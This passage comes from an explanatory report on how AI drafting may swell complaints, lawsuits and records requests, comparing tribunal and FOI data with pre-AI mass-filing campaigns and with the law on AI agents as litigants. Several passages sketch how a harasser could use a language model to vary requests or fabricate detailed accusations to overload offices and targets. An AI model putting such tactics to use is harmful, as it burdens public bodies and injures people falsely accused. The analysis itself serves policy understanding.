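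Commission members gave higher estimates, identifying AI use in 50% to 75% of cases in the six months to March 2026. Some applicants may have forgotten or not admitted that they used AI, but members could also be mistaking formal human writing for a chatbot's. Hatcher says AI language is easy to spot, yet purpose-built detectors have trouble with legal prose, and members may never learn that they guessed wrong.

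The survey measures how many applicants use AI, not how many applied because of it. Suppose applications rose from 100 to 170 and 40% of the current applicants, or 68 people, used AI. AI would account for more than half of the 70 extra applications only if at least 36 of those 68 people would not have applied without it. If 50% of applicants used AI, the same would have to be true of about two in five users. This calculation is rough because the 70% refers to the Commission's total workload and the survey to its applicants.

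Those proportions are plausible. Wolters Kluwer (2026) summarizes research suggesting how AI could bring in new applicants. A chatbot can make the process less daunting for someone who would have given up before applying. It can explain each step and assess the person's prospects, which makes the decision to apply less uncertain. It can also direct people who don't qualify for an unfair dismissal claim toward a general protections claim instead.

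Hatcher's inference is reasonable, but the Commission has not measured how many applications AI caused. It has measured AI use, with some uncertainty. Its data on use should soon improve. From October 20, 2026, people must disclose when and how they used AI to prepare documents, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Use of AI in Commission cases* (2026).

New Zealand's Tenancy Tribunal and Australia's financial complaints authority have reported similar patterns, according to TNW's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. These are too few bodies to generalize from. The Commission's loose evidence rules and low risk of costs orders may make it unusually attractive to people who use chatbots to bring weak cases.

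### Real grievances and invented ones

Gregory Baker, a computing academic with no legal training, won a case against Macquarie University at the Commission in August 2026. According to Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission’s New Powers To Handle AI-generated Claims* (2026), he used ChatGPT and Claude to help organize his evidence and credits an "AI legal team" with helping him win. A count of AI-assisted applications would therefore include his successful claim.

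Other applicants have used AI to support claims with no basis. The law firm Ashurst cites two 2026 decisions, *Hoverd v M & J D Pty Ltd* and *O'Meley v Bara Barang Corporation Ltd*, as examples of a trend that includes hopeless claims and invented contract terms. Deputy President Lake treated misrepresentations to the Commission as evidence of dishonesty rather than ignorance. Ashurst advises employers to compare AI-written submissions with the source documents. This is fairly easy for a contract, since the employer should have its own copy, but it is much harder to disprove an invented conversation.

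Many claims probably fall between these extremes. The worker has a real grievance but a weak legal case, and the chatbot improves only the presentation. Information Age's *AI floods Fair Work claims* reports that Hatcher told the same audience AI can give such claims a "sheen of legal plausibility." But he also said a dismissed worker can learn within minutes that the Commission exists and that the deadline is 21 days, which he called a win for access to justice. Workers who would once have missed the deadline add as much to the Commission's load as those with invented stories, so a rise in applications can't show which group is growing faster.

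### What an unfounded complaint costs the person named

The best accounts of these costs come from Australian employers, who have an interest in emphasizing them. These accounts don't show what a typical employer pays. The law firm Hall & Wilcox, whose briefing treats the new AI rules as welcome news for employers, cites one employer in the Commission's research that reported nearly ten times as many contested dismissals as in early 2024 and blamed AI. Companies have spent hundreds of thousands of dollars defending claims that were speculative or relied on material AI had made up.

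The expense comes partly from the number of arguments. Mondaq's *Better Armed But Not Better Advised*, also written from the employer's side, argues that a good lawyer knows which points to drop, while a chatbot asked for arguments will supply many. The employer then has to assess each one. If it expects to spend A$15,000 defeating a hopeless claim and can't recover the money, it would save A$10,000 by paying the worker A$5,000 to drop it, although other workers might hear about the payment.

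The Commission is testing a way to reduce this burden in general protections disputes. Staff contact both sides within about 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response, and try to resolve the dispute informally. Early results suggest that this can end many cases quickly, which would spare employers some of the work of answering claims with no prospect of success.

A complaint against a licensed professional can do more personal damage. If someone falsely reports a nurse to her state licensing board for stealing medication, the board may ask for a written response and hospital records, and she would be wise to hire a lawyer before answering. Before the board decides whether she did anything wrong, her employer may suspend her or keep her away from patients. She may also have to disclose the investigation if she applies for another job or a license in a second state.

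If the board clears her, she usually has no practical way to recover her legal fees or lost wages from the person who reported her, especially if the report was anonymous. There are few good figures on what such investigations cost innocent people, and even less evidence on complaints written with AI. Boards also depend on complaints to find nurses who really do steal medication, so it would be wrong to assume that most complaints against professionals are malicious.

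A harasser could send the same accusation about the nurse to her licensing board, her employer, the police and a child-protection agency. The four reports would cost just over $1 to generate and take perhaps 40 minutes to submit. Each body may have to assess its copy separately, and confidentiality rules can keep one body from learning that the others received the same accusation.

The harasser can't count on any of the four to act, but officials are more likely to pursue a report with dates, places and a coherent story than a vague one. A language model can supply those details whether or not they are true, and an investigator may have to interview the nurse to check them.

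## Requests for public records and personal data

Someone who wants to burden the nursing board rather than the nurse can request the board's emails. The British and American Freedom of Information Acts both set a basic deadline of 20 working days. British authorities must in most cases hand over the material by then, according to The Bristol Cable's *Transparency matters* (2023), while US agencies only have to decide whether to comply.

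Software can do much of the searching for records. Reading them and redacting what the law protects is slower, because one email may contain both a decision the public is entitled to see and somebody's medical history. Two privacy exemptions made up 61% of all the exemptions US agencies used in fiscal year 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

In Britain, a requester who objects to a refusal or redaction first asks the authority to review its decision. The requester can then complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the British act, and after that appeal to a tribunal.

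### A one-minute request and 290 hours of work

*FOIA-Flooded Elections*, by law professor Rebecca Green, describes a request to Hennepin County, Minnesota, for employee emails containing any of 20 keywords. The county estimated that a computer search would find about 8,700 emails and that reviewing them for private data would take more than 290 hours, or over seven weeks of full-time work for one employee. At $40 an hour, the review would cost more than $11,600. The county gave this estimate in a brief opposing the request, so it may be high, but even a quarter of that time would be nearly two weeks' work.

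A short records request needs only a sentence and a list of words, which takes about a minute to write, so a chatbot would save the sender almost no time. Drafting was never the main obstacle to such a request, whereas it was for a lawsuit. A language model helps more with the work around the request, such as suggesting which records an office is likely to hold, adapting one request for 50 counties and writing an appeal against every redaction.

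Requests can also lead to further requests. *Log 147* (2024), from Australia's communications regulator, ACMA, records a request for internal discussions of all the earlier requests from one email address. Staff identified 78 documents and had to assess them all, then withheld 67 in full and released 11 with redactions.

### Who pays for the answers

US agencies spent about $661 million on the Freedom of Information Act in fiscal 2025 and processed 1.6 million requests, an average of about $405 each. Requesters paid agencies only $2.5 million in total, or about $1.54 per request, whereas a plaintiff pays a fee, coincidentally also $405, to open a federal lawsuit. The average covers very different amounts of work, since agencies closed about half of the requests without deciding whether to release anything, most often because they had no matching records.

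The Department of Justice counts a request as backlogged once it has passed the legal deadline:

| Fiscal year | Requests received | Requests processed | Backlog at year's end | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928,353 | 878,420 | 206,720 | 5,268 |
| 2023 | 1,199,699 | 1,122,211 | 200,843 | 4,944 |
| 2024 | 1,501,432 | 1,499,265 | 267,056 | 5,628 |
| 2025 | 1,707,197 | 1,635,055 | 339,671 | 4,823 |

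The backlog grew by 27% in 2025, partly because agencies lost staff. Many experienced records officers left the government that year, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from OGIS, the federal office that oversees compliance with the act. Each remaining employee processed about 339 requests. At that pace, the 2024 staff could have processed 1.9 million requests and reduced the backlog. The smaller staff could also have reduced it if requests had stayed at their 2024 level.

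Nobody knows how many of the additional requests are due to AI. Total requests have risen steeply since fiscal 2023, the year of ChatGPT's release, but the Department of Homeland Security, which holds immigration files, accounts for more than half of the latest increase. A Justice Department official called the previous year's rise "unprecedented" but could not comment on its causes, according to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024*.

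Australian agencies received far fewer requests than US agencies but spent much more on each. According to a Parliament of Australia briefing, they received 34,706 requests in 2023–24, which cost A$86.2 million and took more than a million staff hours. That is about A$2,480 and 29 hours per request, compared with roughly six hours in the US. The attorney-general cited these costs while promoting a bill to restrict requests, so she had a reason to emphasize them.

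### What records offices report about AI

British regulators and public bodies have described in some detail how AI affects records requests, but mostly without numbers. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that public bodies are receiving more AI-generated requests, some of which misquote the law or need a lot of clarification before staff can start work. This account rests largely on what records officers told the ICO. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies* quotes the guidance as describing requests that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands."

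The Northern Ireland Policing Board tells requesters in *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) that inaccurate or needlessly complex AI text causes delays for them and for staff. The Board has received more requests and more AI-drafted follow-up letters. According to mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026), Scotland's information commissioner, David Hamilton, has also spoken of unprecedented numbers of requests, which he attributes to several factors. mySociety, a charity that helps people contact public bodies, welcomes the easier access but accepts that it has increased the burden on authorities.

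Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26, only 5% more than the previous record two years earlier, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. One of the agency's committees also noted in its minutes a rise in appeals that look AI-generated and make technical claims that are often wrong. If AI has added much to the agency's work, it has probably done so mostly through longer requests and more appeals, which a count of requests doesn't capture. Like the Fair Work Commission's members, records officers usually have to judge AI use from the writing, and may be wrong.

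A web form, rather than AI, seems to have caused a surge in requests to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. eSafety received 550 requests over a short period in mid-2024 and another 367 in early 2025, according to The Point's *Are freedom of information requests truly out of control* (2025). They came through a form that the Free Speech Union of Australia had set up for people who wanted to know what eSafety held about them. The union's co-founder, Reuben Kirkham, described it as "more or less 1990s technology" with no AI. eSafety acknowledges in its own documents that many real people sent the requests. Australian ministers had blamed AI for the surge. One warned that AI makes it possible "for someone to disrupt an agency completely," Startup Daily reports.

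eSafety's *LOG 137 Document Set* (2025) shows that three lawyers handled records requests on top of the agency's other internal legal work. By February 10, 2025, they had 191 requests from the web form, and the agency hired outside help. The Point doubts that these requests were a heavy burden, because eSafety was not among the 18 agencies that spent an average of more than $10,000 per request decided, but average cost is a poor measure of the burden from a sudden burst of requests.

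### The copied requests to US election offices in 2022

A much larger surge reached US election offices a few months before ChatGPT's release. In August 2022, Mike Lindell, a pillow company's chief executive and prominent supporter of Donald Trump, held a conference where speakers handed out templates for requesting election records. Many of the requests that followed were for cast vote records, which Votebeat describes as spreadsheets showing the votes on each anonymous ballot. Federal law requires offices to keep election records for only 22 months, and that period was about to end for the 2020 election. The Current's *Lafayette election officials targeted with records requests spurred by election conspiracies* quotes an MIT researcher who says people filed thousands of requests as the date approached.

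The requests reached offices in nearly two dozen states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump supporters have flooded local election offices with requests* (2022), and some officials suspected that the organizers wanted to cause chaos more than to get information. Maricopa County, Arizona, received about 300 identical requests in one week, KRDO reports. In Brunswick County, North Carolina, a worker spent a full day at a warehouse because of a single request for absentee ballot envelopes, according to Common Dreams (2022). Some senders forgot to fill in the template's "insert county here" placeholder.

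Identical requests take relatively little time to answer because staff can prepare one reply and send it to everyone. If a reply takes eight hours to prepare and five minutes to send, answering 300 identical requests would take 33 hours. If a language model varied the requests so that each asked for slightly different records and needed its own eight-hour search, the searches would take 2,400 hours, more than a year of one employee's work. Staff could probably reuse some searches, but they would have to read every request to find out which ones.

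Green divides the people behind these requests into national ringleaders, local activists who file several requests a week, followers who occasionally copy a template, and people who mean to harass. She thinks many of the activists and followers believed they were protecting elections. A campaign can therefore overwhelm an office even if most of its participants mean no harm.

Some requesters singled out Celia Nabor, an election official in Maricopa County. After she resigned, partly because of the requests, people asked for all of her texts and emails and for any disciplinary records. Others posted her home address and threats online. Requests about an official's work can be part of a campaign against that person, even if the requests alone look much like ordinary scrutiny.

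### Requests for personal data

Private companies also have to answer data subject access requests (DSARs) under European data-protection law. *AI-generated DSARs*, by Slaughter and May, a law firm that advises companies, reports that AI is making these requests more numerous and more complex. Few figures exist because companies, unlike US agencies, don't have to publish annual totals.

A person can request only their own data, so one harasser can't easily send a company hundreds of different requests. But a single request can still be large. If a former employee's name appears in 8,700 emails, the company may have to read as much as Hennepin County did, because it must protect the privacy of the other people mentioned in those emails.

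*Advice to local authorities facing financial restrictions* (Waya and Nisa, 2024) explains that solicitors usually include requests for public records and personal data in the letter announcing a claim. A public body must respond even if it is short of money or would have to disclose much of the same material later in the lawsuit, though it can ask the solicitors whether they still need a full response. When a British council formally declares that it can't balance its budget, the publicity tends to bring in more requests.

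### When an office can refuse

The British act lets an authority refuse a request that is vexatious or would cost too much to answer, as Stone King's *AI-generated Freedom of Information Act requests* explains. Regulations from 2004 set the cost limit at 24 hours of work for central government and 18 for most other bodies. The limit counts time spent finding and extracting records but not time spent redacting them, so it would do little against a request like the one in Hennepin County, where most of the work came after the search.

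To decide whether a request is vexatious, British tribunals consider its burden, the requester's motive, the value of the information and any distress to staff. Under a 2026 ruling published on Open Court Data, the standard is high, and even a vexatious request doesn't automatically end the authority's duty to advise the requester. Refusing requests can also take a lot of work. In another case on the site, the Financial Ombudsman Service refused 32 requests from one person and then carried out three internal reviews in 2022 and 2023. The dispute was still before a tribunal in 2026.

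The ICO says the use of AI doesn't make a request invalid, even if the text cites rulings that don't exist. But an authority may be able to refuse requests if people use AI to repeatedly ask for substantially similar information or to reopen closed matters, according to the law firm Wiggin. If staff suspect that a bot is sending requests with no human involvement, the ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* suggests checking whether the requests meet the Freedom of Information Act's basic requirements, such as including the requester's real name.

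US federal agencies have less power to refuse. They generally can't consider who is asking or why, and they can't reject a request just because it is large. One appeals court accepted a request covering more than a million computerized records because the agency could tell which records the person wanted. The same court later rejected requests that were fairly precise but would have required an unreasonable amount of work.

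Green reports that some states go further. Hawaii can suspend a vexatious requester's right to file for up to two years. Since 2017, agencies in Washington State have been able to deny "bot requests" when one person sends several within 24 hours and answering them would interfere excessively with other essential work. The law defines a bot request as one that the agency reasonably believes a computer program generated automatically. Legislators probably had simple scripts in mind, and it isn't clear whether the definition covers a request that a chatbot drafts and a person sends. The rule also wouldn't apply to an AI agent that sent one request a day.

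### How refusal can be used against journalists and critics

Reporters often need to send many broad requests. For KNKX's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025), journalists asked nearly a dozen cities for two years of their employees' ChatGPT logs. They received thousands of pages and found, among other things, that a chatbot had drafted a mayor's letter supporting a tribe's grant application. An office that judged requests only by their breadth and repetition could mistake these requests for harassment.

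Officials may also want to avoid embarrassment. When Hawaii passed its law on vexatious requesters, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that it was too broad. Kirkham says that eSafety refused to answer three-quarters of the requests from his union's web form because the senders gave a social media handle as their return address. He considers these refusals unlawful.

The Australian bill proposed to ban anonymous requests and charge about A$50 for most requests that don't concern the requester's own information, according to Region (2025). A critic in Media Dragon's *Australia's FOI system is broken but* (2025) argues that banning anonymity would remove protection from whistleblowers and anyone else who fears retaliation. The fee would deter some mass filers, since 1,000 requests would cost about A$50,000, but it would also affect newspapers and campaign groups that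 file regularly.

It matters a great deal who first decides whether a request can be refused. In Britain, the authority that receives the request can refuse it, and a journalist may wait months for a ruling that the refusal was wrong, by which time the story may no longer be news. In Connecticut, an agency that wants relief from a vexatious requester must petition an independent commission, describe the person's conduct under penalty of false statement, and persuade the commission to act. Connecticut's process protects critics better, but an office facing hundreds of requests from different names would have to make its case against each person.

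## Filing at volume before language models

In October 1993, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) granted the Church of Scientology a tax exemption that it had refused for 25 years. By then the church and its members had filed more than 2,000 lawsuits against the agency. Other organizations have since filed in bulk against journalists, voters and people in debt. Each needed some mix of willing people, money, lawyers, templates and a presence near the right court or office, and some of these were much harder to get than others.

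### More than 2,000 lawsuits against the IRS

The dispute began in 1967, when the IRS argued that the main Scientology church was a business that enriched its officials. The Seattle Times' *Scientologists' Deal With IRS* (1997) reports more than 2,000 lawsuits that followed. Religion News Service (1997) counts more than 2,200, filed by the group and its members against the IRS and individual officials, which averages about 85 a year over 26 years.

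Government lawyers had to answer these suits, but the government had more protection than a private defendant. Federal rules give an agency 60 days to respond instead of 21, and a court can't enter a default judgment against the government unless the plaintiff proves the claim with evidence. The suits could take up a lot of the IRS's time, but the agency was unlikely to lose one by missing a deadline.

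The church won its exemption through a settlement with the IRS. Every court had upheld the agency's refusals, according to Frantz, who investigated the case for the New York Times in 1997. Two church leaders approached the agency in October 1991, and the two sides settled two years later. The church paid $12.5 million, dropped the suits and agreed to stop helping members who had sued. In return, the IRS granted the exemption and ended its audits of 13 Scientology organizations. According to MacDonald, who reported the terms for the Wall Street Journal, any member who sued again over claims from before the settlement could face IRS penalties.

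The IRS wanted the lawsuits to stop, since it negotiated an end to them and protection against new ones. But they were only part of the pressure. According to a press report reposted by the Cult Education Institute, private detectives investigated the backgrounds of IRS staff, and the church helped finance a group of agency whistle-blowers. An IRS spokesman said the agency had based its decision on "voluminous information." The case shows that a campaign with thousands of lawsuits can end well for the filer, but it doesn't show that the lawsuits alone would have been enough.

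Scientologists also sued a much smaller target, the Cult Awareness Network. Christianity Today reported that members filed 20 suits against it in 48 hours and about 35 in all, in courts across the country. Most of the suits accused the network of religious discrimination because it would not let Scientologists join. If each suit had cost $3,000 to get dismissed, the network would have spent $105,000. Different people signed the suits, so a judge could not have ended the campaign by restricting one vexatious litigant.

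### The Universal Church's lawsuits in Brazil

On December 15, 2007, the newspaper Folha de S. Paulo published a report by Elvira Lobato on the business empire of the Universal Church of the Kingdom of God, a large Brazilian church. Members soon began suing her and the newspaper, claiming the article had offended their faith. Brazzil's *Evangelical Media Empire in Brazil Goes to Court to Intimidate Press* counted more than 35 suits in 16 states by January 30, 2008. *More than 50 civil defamation suits filed against daily and reporter* (2008), by CPJ, a group that defends journalists, reported at least 54 in February. The number had reached 105 by January 2009, according to IFEX, a network of free-expression groups.

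Each plaintiff sued individually, but a lawyer for Folha told Brazzil that the texts overlapped by 90%, cited the same Bible passages and made the same complaint of harassment in the street. The plaintiffs had filed in small towns far from the state capitals, and Brazzil reported that Lobato might have to travel to more than 30 of them. At two days a trip, 30 hearings would have taken her three months of working days, while each plaintiff might have spent a morning on the case.

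Lobato and the newspaper won all of the first 58 compensation suits that judges decided, with 47 still pending. But the suits had kept Lobato and the newspaper's lawyers busy from the moment the courts scheduled hearings.

The writer João Paulo Cuenca faced a similar campaign without the backing of a large newspaper. In June 2020 he tweeted an adaptation of an old anticlerical line about strangling the last king with the guts of the last priest, replacing the king with a Bolsonaro and the priest with a Universal Church pastor. Media Defence's *Over 140 Lawsuits Filed against Journalist João Paulo Cuenca in Brazil* reports that pastors sued him in almost every state except São Paulo, where he lives. Agenda do Poder, a Brazilian news site, counts 144 similar suits in 19 states.

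Most of the suits were in small-claims courts, which charge no fee for a first hearing and don't require a lawyer for smaller sums. The defendant has to appear in person, and he has to pay any award before he can appeal, so one judge sympathetic to a plaintiff could do real damage. If each of 144 suits had an independent 1% chance of success, Cuenca would have had a 76% chance of losing at least one.

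Media Defence, which helps journalists with legal costs, calls the suits "obviously coordinated." Federal prosecutors later sued the church itself and asked for at least R$5 million in damages for harm to press freedom. An appeals court has ruled that their case belongs in federal court.

In May 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court decided two cases that press associations had brought about this tactic. It defined judicial harassment as filing numerous suits over the same facts in different places, with the aim or effect of intimidating a journalist or news outlet or making their defense too difficult or expensive. A target can now ask to have all the suits moved to the court where they live. This would have spared Cuenca the travel, the most expensive part of his defense. The rule would apply even if every plaintiff used different wording, because the test is whether the suits concern the same facts.

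The campaigns needed a church member or pastor in each town where someone sued. An organization without local branches could have copied the complaint but would have had nobody to file it.

### Mass challenges to Georgia's voter rolls

In the US state of Georgia, a registered voter can challenge another person's right to vote in the same county. The challenge must be in writing and state specific grounds, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The county elections board then decides whether there is probable cause to act on it. If there is, the challenged voter may have to prove where they live before their ballot counts.

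On December 18, 2020, the Texas group True the Vote announced that it would challenge 364,541 Georgia voters before two US Senate runoffs on January 5. It had compared the voter rolls with change-of-address notices filed with the postal service. It actually challenged about 250,000 voters, according to Niesse (2024).

The shortage of local volunteers helps explain the gap. The group had a volunteer in only 65 of 159 counties, and an expert witness examined its files for those 65. These figures come from *Fair Fight Inc. v. True the Vote* (2024), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia on whether the challenges amounted to illegal voter intimidation.

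The volunteers contributed little beyond their names. The court found that True the Vote itself typically emailed the challenges to the county, without the volunteer reviewing them. Ron Johnson, who helped recruit the volunteers, was surprised to learn that his name was on challenges to about 2,300 voters. Joseph Martin, a volunteer in tiny Taliaferro County, asked to see his list of 37 people and looked into three of them. Two were eligible to vote, and the county had already dealt with the third. He withdrew, but True the Vote had already filed a challenge on his behalf.

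More careful checking would have found many other mistakes. The expert counted over 6,000 challenged voters who had already registered at their new address and 397 who lived on military installations. In one county, all 9,000-plus records had a town name in place of the zip code. The judge wrote that the list "utterly lacked reliability."

He still ruled for True the Vote, because the plaintiffs had not proved voter intimidation. The plaintiffs appealed. Courthouse News' *11th Circuit looks for voter intimidation in 2020 election challenges by conservatives* reports that True the Vote admitted in April 2025 that none of its challenges had succeeded.

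In 2021, Georgia's legislature specified that one voter could file unlimited challenges to other voters' eligibility. ProPublica later obtained records from 30 counties and found that six activists had filed about 89,000 of roughly 100,000 challenges. Three people wheeled eight boxes of affidavits into one election office on dollies. Frank Schneider, a retired finance executive in Forsyth County, began with 13 challenges in March 2022 and filed nearly 15,800 in October.

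About 11,100 of the 100,000 challenges succeeded, at least in part. Boards removed at least 2,350 voters from the rolls and marked at least 8,700 as challenged. One of the removed voters, Joseph Riggs, was living in a tent and used a post office box as his address. He worried that attending the hearing would mean unpaid time off work and an expensive ride, and he did not vote that year. In Fulton County, a cancer patient with a weakened immune system waited nearly two hours in a crowded room to defend his registration. Counties also had to pay for extra hearings, thousands of letters, lawyers and technology consultants.

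Later challenges mostly failed. The Associated Press's *Republicans challenge more than 63,000 voters in Georgia, but few removed* found that boards had removed or marked fewer than 800 of the people challenged after July 1, 2024, or a little over 1%. Forsyth County accounted for 635 of them. The challengers had better software by then, including EagleAI, which helps people find registrations to question. OPB's *A data tool being used to challenge voter registrations is raising many* (2024) describes a county party chairman who came to a hearing with a list of just under 800 voters. EagleAI mainly helps by matching records, not by writing. Faster matching produced longer lists, but the boards still wanted evidence about each person.

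Some boards also expected challengers to appear in person. In 2020, James Cooper, another True the Vote recruiter, complained that counties were scaring off volunteers by making them "make their case." In October 2024, Bryan County's board dismissed a batch of challenges because the person who had filed them did not come to the hearing, although the room was full of voters who did.

The challenges have continued despite their low success rate. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a voting-rights group that opposes them, says they have become more common around the country, particularly in Georgia.

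### Debt collectors and defendants who do not appear

Debt collectors file far more lawsuits than any of these campaigns. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020) estimates that debt suits rose from under 1.7 million in 1993, or one in nine civil cases, to about 4 million in 2013, or one in four. A few companies bring most of them. Debt Collection Lab's *How State Policies Affect Court Judgments in Debt Collection Lawsuits* found that less than 1% of plaintiffs filed more than half of the suits in three of the four jurisdictions it studied.

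Debt collectors sue different people for money, so their suits are not usually lawfare against a chosen target, but they show what happens when many defendants fail to respond. A person sued over a debt has to answer the complaint or appear in court, and most do neither. Consumers took part in fewer than 10% of the 2.2 million California cases covered by Debt Collection Lab's *One-Sided Litigation*. Where data exist, more than 70% of debt suits have ended in default judgments, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Growth in Debt Lawsuits Presents Challenges for Courts, Consumers* (2020). After a default judgment, the collector can take money from the person's wages or bank account.

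A lawyer signs nearly every debt collection complaint. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *To Reform Debt Collection Litigation, Courts Need Better Data* (2022) reports that often fewer than 4% of defendants have a lawyer. The supporting affidavits may come from "robo-signers," employees who sign sworn statements in bulk and probably know nothing about the case. Debt Collection Lab points out that collectors can win this way without producing rigorous proof of the debt, because nobody contests it.

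Suppose a collector files 1,000 suits at $200 each, wins 700 by default and collects an average of $500 from each of those defendants. It pays $200,000 in court fees and receives $350,000, which leaves $150 per suit for all other expenses. That covers half an hour of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, so the collector has to draft its suits from a template. The money it collects will cover the court fees as long as most defendants don't respond.

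Having a lawyer is associated with a 91.1% lower chance of a default judgment. Some of that difference must be because people who hire a lawyer already intend to fight. Even so, a harasser who copied the collectors' methods against a company with lawyers would get very few defaults and would have to pay the fees himself.

### What the campaigns lacked

None of the four campaigns ran short of text. The limits came from other things, most of which a language model can't supply:

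| What a campaign needs | How it limited these campaigns | Can a language model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| People entitled to file | True the Vote had volunteers in 65 of 159 counties | No |
| People who will appear | Hearings put off Georgia volunteers | No |
| Money for fees and lawyers | Debt collectors need enough defaults to cover their costs | Only the part spent on drafting and research |
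| Facts about each target | Georgia boards rejected lists based on matched records | Partly, if it can search records, but it may repeat their errors |
| Complaints, letters and forms | A template was enough | Yes, and it can vary them |

A large church already has thousands of potential plaintiffs, so cheaper drafting would help it only slightly. A person with no such group can use a chatbot to write 100 complaints in the names of 100 people, but if those people don't exist or didn't agree, he is committing fraud, and the campaign may fail when a court asks one of them to appear. The number of people he needs depends on who the law allows to sign and appear, which differs between courts and agencies.

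Tips and records requests are an exception because they often require no fee or appearance. One person can send thousands without recruiting anyone, as two people apparently did with tips to the SEC.

### Had templates already made drafting cheap?

The historical cases support the argument that language models add little to mass filing, because people could already copy a template. The immigration applicants who petitioned Vermont's federal court could have copied one. Debt collectors still use forms with so little prose that Stanford's researchers found almost no AI text in them.

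An estimate for the Lobato suits shows how strong this argument can be. If a lawyer spent ten hours writing the original complaint and each of the 105 plaintiffs spent 15 minutes adding their own details, drafting would have taken about 36 hours. If each plaintiff then spent four hours going to court, the hearings would have taken 420 hours. A chatbot that made drafting instantaneous would have saved only 8% of the campaign's labor.

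But a template also saves work for the recipients, as with the identical records requests that election offices received in 2022. Folha's lawyers could also cite the shared wording as evidence of coordination. Without it, they could still have shown that the suits were connected, because all the plaintiffs belonged to the same church and were suing over the same article. Varied wording would probably have done more to raise the newspaper's legal costs than to hide the campaign.

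A language model could have had a larger effect in Georgia, where Forsyth County's board dismissed about 28,500 of Schneider's challenges together because they all relied on the same unreliable method of matching databases. If a language model had written a separate argument for each voter, and the board had spent five minutes on each, the review would have taken 2,375 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The board might still have noticed that the arguments all relied on the same matching method and dismissed them together.

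Templates are also much less useful to one person filing many times. The Universal Church's pastors could all use the same complaint because each claimed that he personally had been offended. Someone who sues alone and loses generally can't bring the same claim against the same defendant again, so he needs new claims, and he has to answer the defense's arguments in each case. No template can anticipate all of that, so he used to have to write it himself or pay a lawyer. A chatbot can now write it for a few dollars, but he still has to sign the papers, pay the fees and attend any hearings.

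## Where the law requires a human being or a licensed lawyer

An AI agent can't sue in its own name. Only a legal person can, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, that the law allows to hold rights and be sued. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, AI agents are not legal persons in any jurisdiction, and the law attributes their actions to their owners. A lawsuit conducted by an agent therefore needs a person or a company as the plaintiff. Some other filings don't require a named person.

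### Capacity to sue and an injury of one's own

An AI agent, as opposed to its owner, lacks the capacity to sue in federal court. Under Rule 17 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person's capacity to sue generally depends on the law of their home state, and a corporation's on the law under which it was created. For most other plaintiffs, it depends on the law of the state where the court is located. An agent has no home state or corporate charter, and no state gives software the capacity to sue.

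Rule 17 also lets a guardian or "next friend" sue on behalf of a minor or an incompetent person, meaning an adult who can't manage a lawsuit. An AI agent would have to be a person before a human could sue as its next friend, because the rule covers only those two groups.

The agent would also need standing, which means a concrete harm that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Even people can find this test hard to meet. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for terrorists or other serious criminals. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could sue over the bureau's careless procedures. An agent has no credit, property or body, so it is hard to see how a bureau could harm it. If an error costs the agent's owner money, the owner is the one who has been harmed.

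A monkey has come closer to passing these tests than any software. In 2011, a macaque in Indonesia took pictures of itself with the photographer David Slater's camera. The campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) later sued Slater on behalf of the monkey, which it called Naruto, for copyright infringement. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), the federal appeals court for the western states accepted that an animal could have standing under the Constitution, because it was bound by an earlier ruling about whales and dolphins. But it held that animals can't sue under the Copyright Act because Congress hasn't plainly authorized them to. It also rejected PETA as the monkey's next friend.

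On this reasoning, Congress could probably let software sue by passing a statute, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

The rule that software can't sue does very little to protect a target from the person who runs the software, because that person can sue in their own name. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to copyright a picture and listed his AI system as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler could sue because the rejected application was his own. He lost because the law requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to take up his case in March 2026 (Hiltzik, 2026, *In two new court cases*).

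### Signatures, oaths and hearings

*Appearance personally or by counsel* (2021), a section of the U.S. Code, lets parties in federal court conduct their cases "personally or by counsel." In a case about a mother who wanted to represent her children, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, treated those words as a complete list of the ways to appear. An AI agent is neither the party nor a lawyer, so it can't represent its owner even if the owner wants it to.

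Rule 11(a) requires every paper to be signed by a lawyer, or by the party if they have no lawyer. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly corrects the omission. By presenting a paper, the signer also certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. *From Process to Evidence* describes a New York model rule that explicitly applies this duty to AI. Judges there have been able to adopt it since June 2026. Under the rule, anyone who signs an AI-assisted filing certifies that they have carefully reviewed it. Where a judge adopts the rule, it also binds people without lawyers.

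In the federal courts' electronic filing system, a person's name on the signature block counts as a signature if the filing goes through that person's account with their authorization. The clerk can't tell whether the account holder read the document or let an AI agent decide what to file. Leaving that decision to an agent would violate the duty of reasonable inquiry, but the document would still reach the docket. Rule 11(a)'s signature requirement therefore gives the court someone to hold responsible, but it doesn't ensure that anyone has read the filing.

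The rules are stricter for people without lawyers, who must file on paper unless a court order or local rule allows them to file electronically.

Most federal complaints don't need an oath, but several important steps do. A plaintiff who wants a temporary restraining order before the defendant has heard of the lawsuit must support the request with sworn facts. Witnesses must swear or affirm that they will tell the truth. Software can't commit perjury, so an oath in its name would be worthless. An adult must also deliver the summons, although the plaintiff can hire someone to do it.

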